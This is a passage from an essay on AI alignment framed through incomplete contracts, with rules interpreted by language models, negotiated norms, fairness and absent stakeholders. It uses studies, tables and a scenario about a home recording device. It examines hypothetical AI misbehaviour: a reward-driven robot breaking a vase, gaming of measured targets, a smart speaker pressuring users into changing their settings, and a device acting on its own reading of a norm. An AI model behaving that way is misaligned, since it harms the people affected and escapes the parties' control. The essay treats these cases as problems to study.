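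Some gaps are oversights, and others exist because drafting takes effort or because no court could verify the missing fact. Parties also leave gaps on purpose, sometimes because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or to let a court fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that the reward an engineer specifies for a machine will routinely differ from what people want, however careful the engineer is. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to assign the right reward to every possible output for every input.

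Contracts work even when they leave things out because people read them against a background of law and custom. Suppose somebody hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes will knock it over.

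A rule against breaking vases would not fix the robot's behavior. If the boxes contained medical equipment for injured people, nobody would care about the vase, unless the patients considered it sacred and believed that breaking it would hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want robots to predict how a community would judge an action. They treat this as a separate task from learning any individual's preferences, because a norm is a pattern in a group.

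They also warn against rewarding only what is easy to measure. Schools that pay teachers by test scores get more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests miss. Similarly, if the parties check only whether the device plays its notice within a minute, the manufacturer may build one that plays it on time but too unclearly to understand.

### Language models as readers of rules

A current language model will usually guess that people want the vase left whole and that the household did not have burglars in mind. Success on such easy cases does not show that language models have solved this problem since 2018. Hard cases are a better test, and researchers can at least measure whether different models interpret a rule in the same way.

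He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Five openly available models judged whether chatbot answers complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the five were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. That share was above 85% for a rule about recognising universal equality and another about desiring only humanity's benefit.

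He and colleagues measure disagreement as entropy, H = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of interpreters who reach a given verdict. With yes-or-no verdicts and logarithms to base 2, a unanimous panel of five scores 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97.

They tried two remedies from the law. One was to instruct every model to interpret the rule in the same way, for instance narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. This usually reduced disagreement, though the best instruction varied from rule to rule. The other was to have a program rewrite the rule until one model, reading it in twelve different ways, gave nearly the same verdict each time. In shortened form, three of the results were:

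| Original duty | Rewritten duty | Disagreement before | Disagreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| oppose torture and slavery | do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy | do not infringe anyone's privacy | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| minimise threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |

Verdicts under the rewritten rule are much more consistent, but the rule's duties change too. A chatbot that describes slavery without criticising it breaches the original rule and complies with the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a stakeholder who had insisted on the word "oppose" surely would. He et al. accept that more consistent verdicts may still miss what the rule-maker intended.

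Newer models have the same difficulty with the clauses that agreements need most. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote twelve rules for people who counsel others in text conversations, each in four forms: a plain requirement, a negated sentence with the same meaning, a requirement with a condition, and a requirement with an equivalent exception. Six inexpensive models from three companies applied the rules. The table gives the average agreement between models from different companies on the short test cases, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

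| Form of the rule | Rule in English | Rule in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| plain requirement | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| negated | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| with a condition | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| with an exception | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Individual models also gave different verdicts on two rules with the same meaning in 11% to 15% of cases. In one case, a model's output correctly stated that the counsellor had summarised the conversation, then reported a breach of the rule that the counsellor must not finish without summarising.

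Han and Kim had no human verdicts to compare with the models' verdicts, and a language model wrote their test material. The six models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, contradicted itself in at most 3.5% of comparable cases, although almost a tenth of its verdicts were missing. Better models may therefore stop misreading exceptions, but they cannot find a decision that the parties never made.

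They also gave models 36 cases in which the literal reading of a rule led to one verdict and its writer's intention to another. The share of literal verdicts ranged from 43% to 92%, depending on the model and the language of the rule. A manufacturer that replaced one model with another could therefore turn a device that warns burglars into one that does not, without changing the wording of the agreement.

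Small changes to the question can have the same effect. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked older models whether insurance policies covered 138 losses, phrasing each question in nine ways. GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine versions in only five cases, though some versions contained double negatives, which confuse people as well. In one case, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint through her floor, and she claimed for "escape of water". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying, but only 17% of the people asked thought the policy covered her. Purushothama and colleagues warn that a party with a stake in the outcome could keep rephrasing the question until it gets the answer it wants from the model.

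A model may sound certain about what an ambiguous term means even when its answer depends on the prompt. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a US judge who wanted to know whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping. The model gave an unqualified yes under some prompts and a no under others.

People disagree about hard cases too, which is why legal systems have courts. A court's reading binds even those who think it wrong, and later courts follow it. The parties could give a model that role by specifying in their agreement the exact model, the form of the question and the method of interpretation. That would make verdicts more predictable, although whoever chose the model would have some influence over the results, and replacing the model would have to count as amending the agreement. The parties could also record their reasons for each norm. He et al. point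 out that judges can consult records of legislative debates, whereas the developers of AI constitutions leave no comparable record.

### Norms for a role instead of anyone's preferences

Even if everyone understands the agreement the same way, they may ask why a machine should follow it instead of doing what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest answer. It argues that people form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone cares about rather than the goal a machine should pursue. One person's preferences may also be incomplete or vary with the setting.

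Serving many people is harder still. Under a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, if each person's preferences and the machine's all satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its goal must be a weighted sum:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is how good outcome x is for person i, and wᵢ is that person's weight. To use the formula, someone must measure a visitor's embarrassment and a household's security on the same scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any neutral scale exists. They add that computing the best outcome for everyone is intractable, and that no company able to build such a machine would have an incentive to do so.

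Under one proposal, a machine should follow norms that the affected parties have negotiated for its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, which includes respect for people it does not serve. The parties can accept such norms for selfish reasons, and they only have to debate a limited set of requirements, rather than rank every possible outcome.

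Their example of copyright shows the difference. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, so adding up their wishes would favour such a chatbot. Under negotiated norms, the writers could have a veto because they have a good reason to object.

This is a strong argument against simply adding up preferences, but a weaker defence of any particular agreement. The norms deserve respect only if the negotiation was fair, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely leave open what would make it fair.

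### When everyone agrees on something wrong

Suppose the household, the manufacturer and an insurer agree that domestic staff do not count as visitors. Their agreement then allows the device to record the cleaner in secret. The text is clear and all three parties benefit. The cleaner might even sign it, if she has only worked in houses where staff had no privacy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, so her signature would prove little.

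The contractualist theory that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon published in 1998 offers a reply. It holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Because this depends on the reasons people have for rejecting a principle, an agreement can fail the test even if everyone accepted it. The cleaner has a good reason to reject secret recording, and the household could protect its silver nearly as well by telling her about the device, so their agreement fails.

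This reply stops working when both sides have strong reasons. Parents may want to record a nanny without her knowledge because their baby cannot report mistreatment. The nanny has a reason to object, and thoughtful people will disagree about which side's objection is reasonable. Someone must then judge, and the word "reasonable" is itself open-textured. If the device or its maker judges, the parties no longer control the result.

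Defenders of fair procedure respond that people will always disagree about what is right, so the best they can hope for is a process that gives each of them a proper say. This reply is much stronger in some situations than in others, as a distinction John Rawls drew in 1971 shows. If people place fair bets, any resulting distribution of the winnings is fair, because there is no other standard to judge it by. But in a criminal trial, a jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

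Whether a device keeps recordings for seven days or ten is close to the first situation, so a fair vote is enough to settle it. Secretly recording the cleaner is more like the trial. The usual safeguard is to make some matters non-negotiable, as Autili and colleagues do when they treat the law as a fixed limit on what a drone's stakeholders may negotiate. But people also make the laws, and they can agree on unjust ones.

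### The stronger party writes the terms

An agreement can benefit everyone and still be lopsided. Suppose a care robot creates benefits worth 100. Without an agreement, the manufacturer could sell to someone else and gain 40, while the user would have nothing. In a standard model of bargaining, each side receives what it would have had anyway plus half of the remaining 60, so the manufacturer gets 70 and the user gets 30.

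| User's alternative | Surplus to divide | Manufacturer receives | User receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| 20, from a rival robot | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Each agreement leaves both sides better off than no agreement would. The user's needs are the same in each, but having an alternative raises their share by a third. Mutual benefit is therefore a poor measure of fairness unless the starting positions were fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attach this condition to mutual benefit.

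To make agreements fair, Rawls imagined people choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in society they will occupy. A negotiator who might turn out to be the user would not accept terms that exploit users. In one experiment, participants chose rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them. They became more concerned about fairness and more supportive of protecting the worst-off.

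Volunteers in an experiment can imagine themselves behind the veil of ignorance, but a manufacturer's negotiators know who pays them, and their employer can refuse to sign whatever they would have chosen there. The veil also doesn't address unequal information. For example, only the manufacturer may know how often its detector mistakes a joke for a threat. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a party may keep quiet about a missing case because raising it would reveal something that costs that party money. A regulator that requires manufacturers to publish error rates would probably improve the terms more than any thought experiment.

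### Those who were not in the room

The visitor took no part in negotiating the norm about recording. The agreement can restrain the device for his benefit, because a promise between two people may protect a third. It is much harder to see how the agreement could oblige him to accept being recorded. Staying after he hears the notice is weak evidence of consent if he has come to repair the boiler or to see his mother.

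Liao and colleagues' avatars already argue on behalf of absent parties, so a visitor, a heron or a person born in 2060 could technically have one too. The difficulty is deciding who writes the norms for such an avatar.

Contractualists have suggested several kinds of representative. Scanlon considered letting a trustee raise objections for an animal. Rawls's parties do not know which generation they belong to, so they have a reason to care about later ones. But Rawls left animals outside his theory of justice, and herons cannot dismiss a trustee who misjudges what they need. If the agency that flies the drone also appoints the trustee, the trustee will probably raise only mild objections for the herons.

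A defender of fair procedure could propose giving absent people a hearing later, with a right to have the norms changed. This works for visitors, who can complain once they find out about the recording. It doesn't help herons, and people born in 2060 will get their hearing only after the damage is done.

Seth Baum argued in 2020 that if an AI system is to act on society's ethical views, its designers must first settle whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them, rather than leave these decisions to the machine. Most methods for voting and negotiation deal with measuring and combining views. Baum calls the question of whose views count "standing", and the answer can determine the result before anyone votes.

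If everyone whom the agent affects should help negotiate the agreement, the parties need to know its terms before they can choose who negotiates them, because the terms determine who is affected. For example, the neighbours are unaffected and get no say if the device may record only indoors, but if it may record the street, they should have been consulted before anyone allowed it. Including everyone whom any proposed version might affect avoids this circularity but makes the list very long.

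In practice, an authority draws up the list of stakeholders. It helps if that authority has no stake in the result, publishes the list and lets people who are missing from it claim a place. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving extra weight to those who bear the most harm, partly because they tend to know most about it. For most products the final authority would be a state, and the agreement would overlook the same people the state does, for instance residents who can't vote.

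### A person who changes their mind

A written norm records what a person accepted on a certain day. An avatar built from such norms will keep arguing for them until someone updates it, even if the person no longer accepts them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference change. In the first, a user may learn something, for instance that the smart speaker's recordings never leave the house, and stop worrying. The new preference is better informed, and the agent should follow it. In the second, people's preferences change because their values drift or because they get used to what they cannot avoid. The later preference is then no better informed than the earlier one, and researchers have no agreed test for which changes are legitimate.

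The agent itself may have caused the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with such systems. If a smart speaker asks every evening to change its privacy settings, the user may eventually agree, and a record of satisfied preferences would not show whether the user was persuaded or just tired of being asked. The paper also warns that a snapshot of someone's preferences can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. The constant renegotiation that Autili and colleagues propose would keep the snapshot current but give the speaker more opportunities to wear people down.

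Sometimes a person wants a norm because they expect to change their mind. Suppose a woman in the early stages of dementia asks her care robot to call for help after any fall, even if she tells it not to. Six months later she falls and tells it not to call. She may have reconsidered, or she may be in the confused state she planned for. If the robot always obeys her latest instruction, she cannot make such a plan.

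A reasonable compromise is to let people withdraw norms that protect only themselves, but with a delay. The woman could cancel her instruction on a calm morning, and the change would take effect two days later.

### When a case falls outside the agreement

The device in the kitchen has less than a minute to decide what to do about the man from the window, and it first has to recognise that the case is doubtful. The work on interpretation suggests having several models read the norm and treating the case as open if their verdicts differ. This method misses cases in which all the models make the same mistake. Using models from different companies may not help much, since Han and Kim found that models from one company agreed with each other hardly more than models from different companies did.

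If the readings differ, the device can refuse to act without clear authority, ask someone, or apply the norm's purpose. The device hasn't determined whether the man is a burglar or the daughter's boyfriend.

| Response | What the device does | If he is a burglar | If he is the boyfriend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | stops recording and deletes what it has | the police have no evidence | nobody holds a secret recording of him |
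| Ask | records silently and messages the household | the household tells it to continue | the parents may keep a secret recording of him |
| Apply the purpose | records silently, but locks the file and tells him later | the police can apply to see the file | he can have the file deleted |

Refusing is often right when someone asks an assistant for something that nobody authorised. But a device that is already recording has no neutral option, because it favours the burglar if it stops and the household if it continues. For a care robot that finds a person on the floor, refusing to act could be the worst choice.

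**Asking** the household may settle this at once if it recognises the boyfriend. But the norm exists to protect visitors from the household, so the device would be asking the party that the norm restrains. Economists who study incomplete contracts say that someone must have authority to decide what the contract leaves open. In the models that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, that authority should go to the party whose unwritten decisions most affect the joint gain. That is probably the household, since the joint gain covers only the people who signed and leaves out the visitor's interests. An independent complaints office would be fairer, but it is unlikely to answer within a minute.

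**Applying the purpose** has a long history in law. In 1958 the legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked Hart whether a ban on vehicles would stop a town from mounting a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought nobody could answer without knowing what the ban was for. The norm about recording has at least two plausible purposes. It may exist to let guests choose what they reveal, in which case a burglar has little claim to its protection. But if it exists to stop households from recording people in secret, it should apply to him too, because a household could otherwise call anyone a burglar. Locking the file serves both purposes fairly well. However, none of the parties agreed to that, and a device free to invent terms could invent worse ones.

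This device should probably apply the purpose briefly and then ask. It can't take back a warning or restore a deleted file, but it can delete a locked file later. So it should record silently, lock the file, and pass the case to the complaints office. If nobody claims the file within a week, the device should delete it by default. It should also log the case for the parties, who now have to decide whether "visitor" includes a man who comes in through the window.
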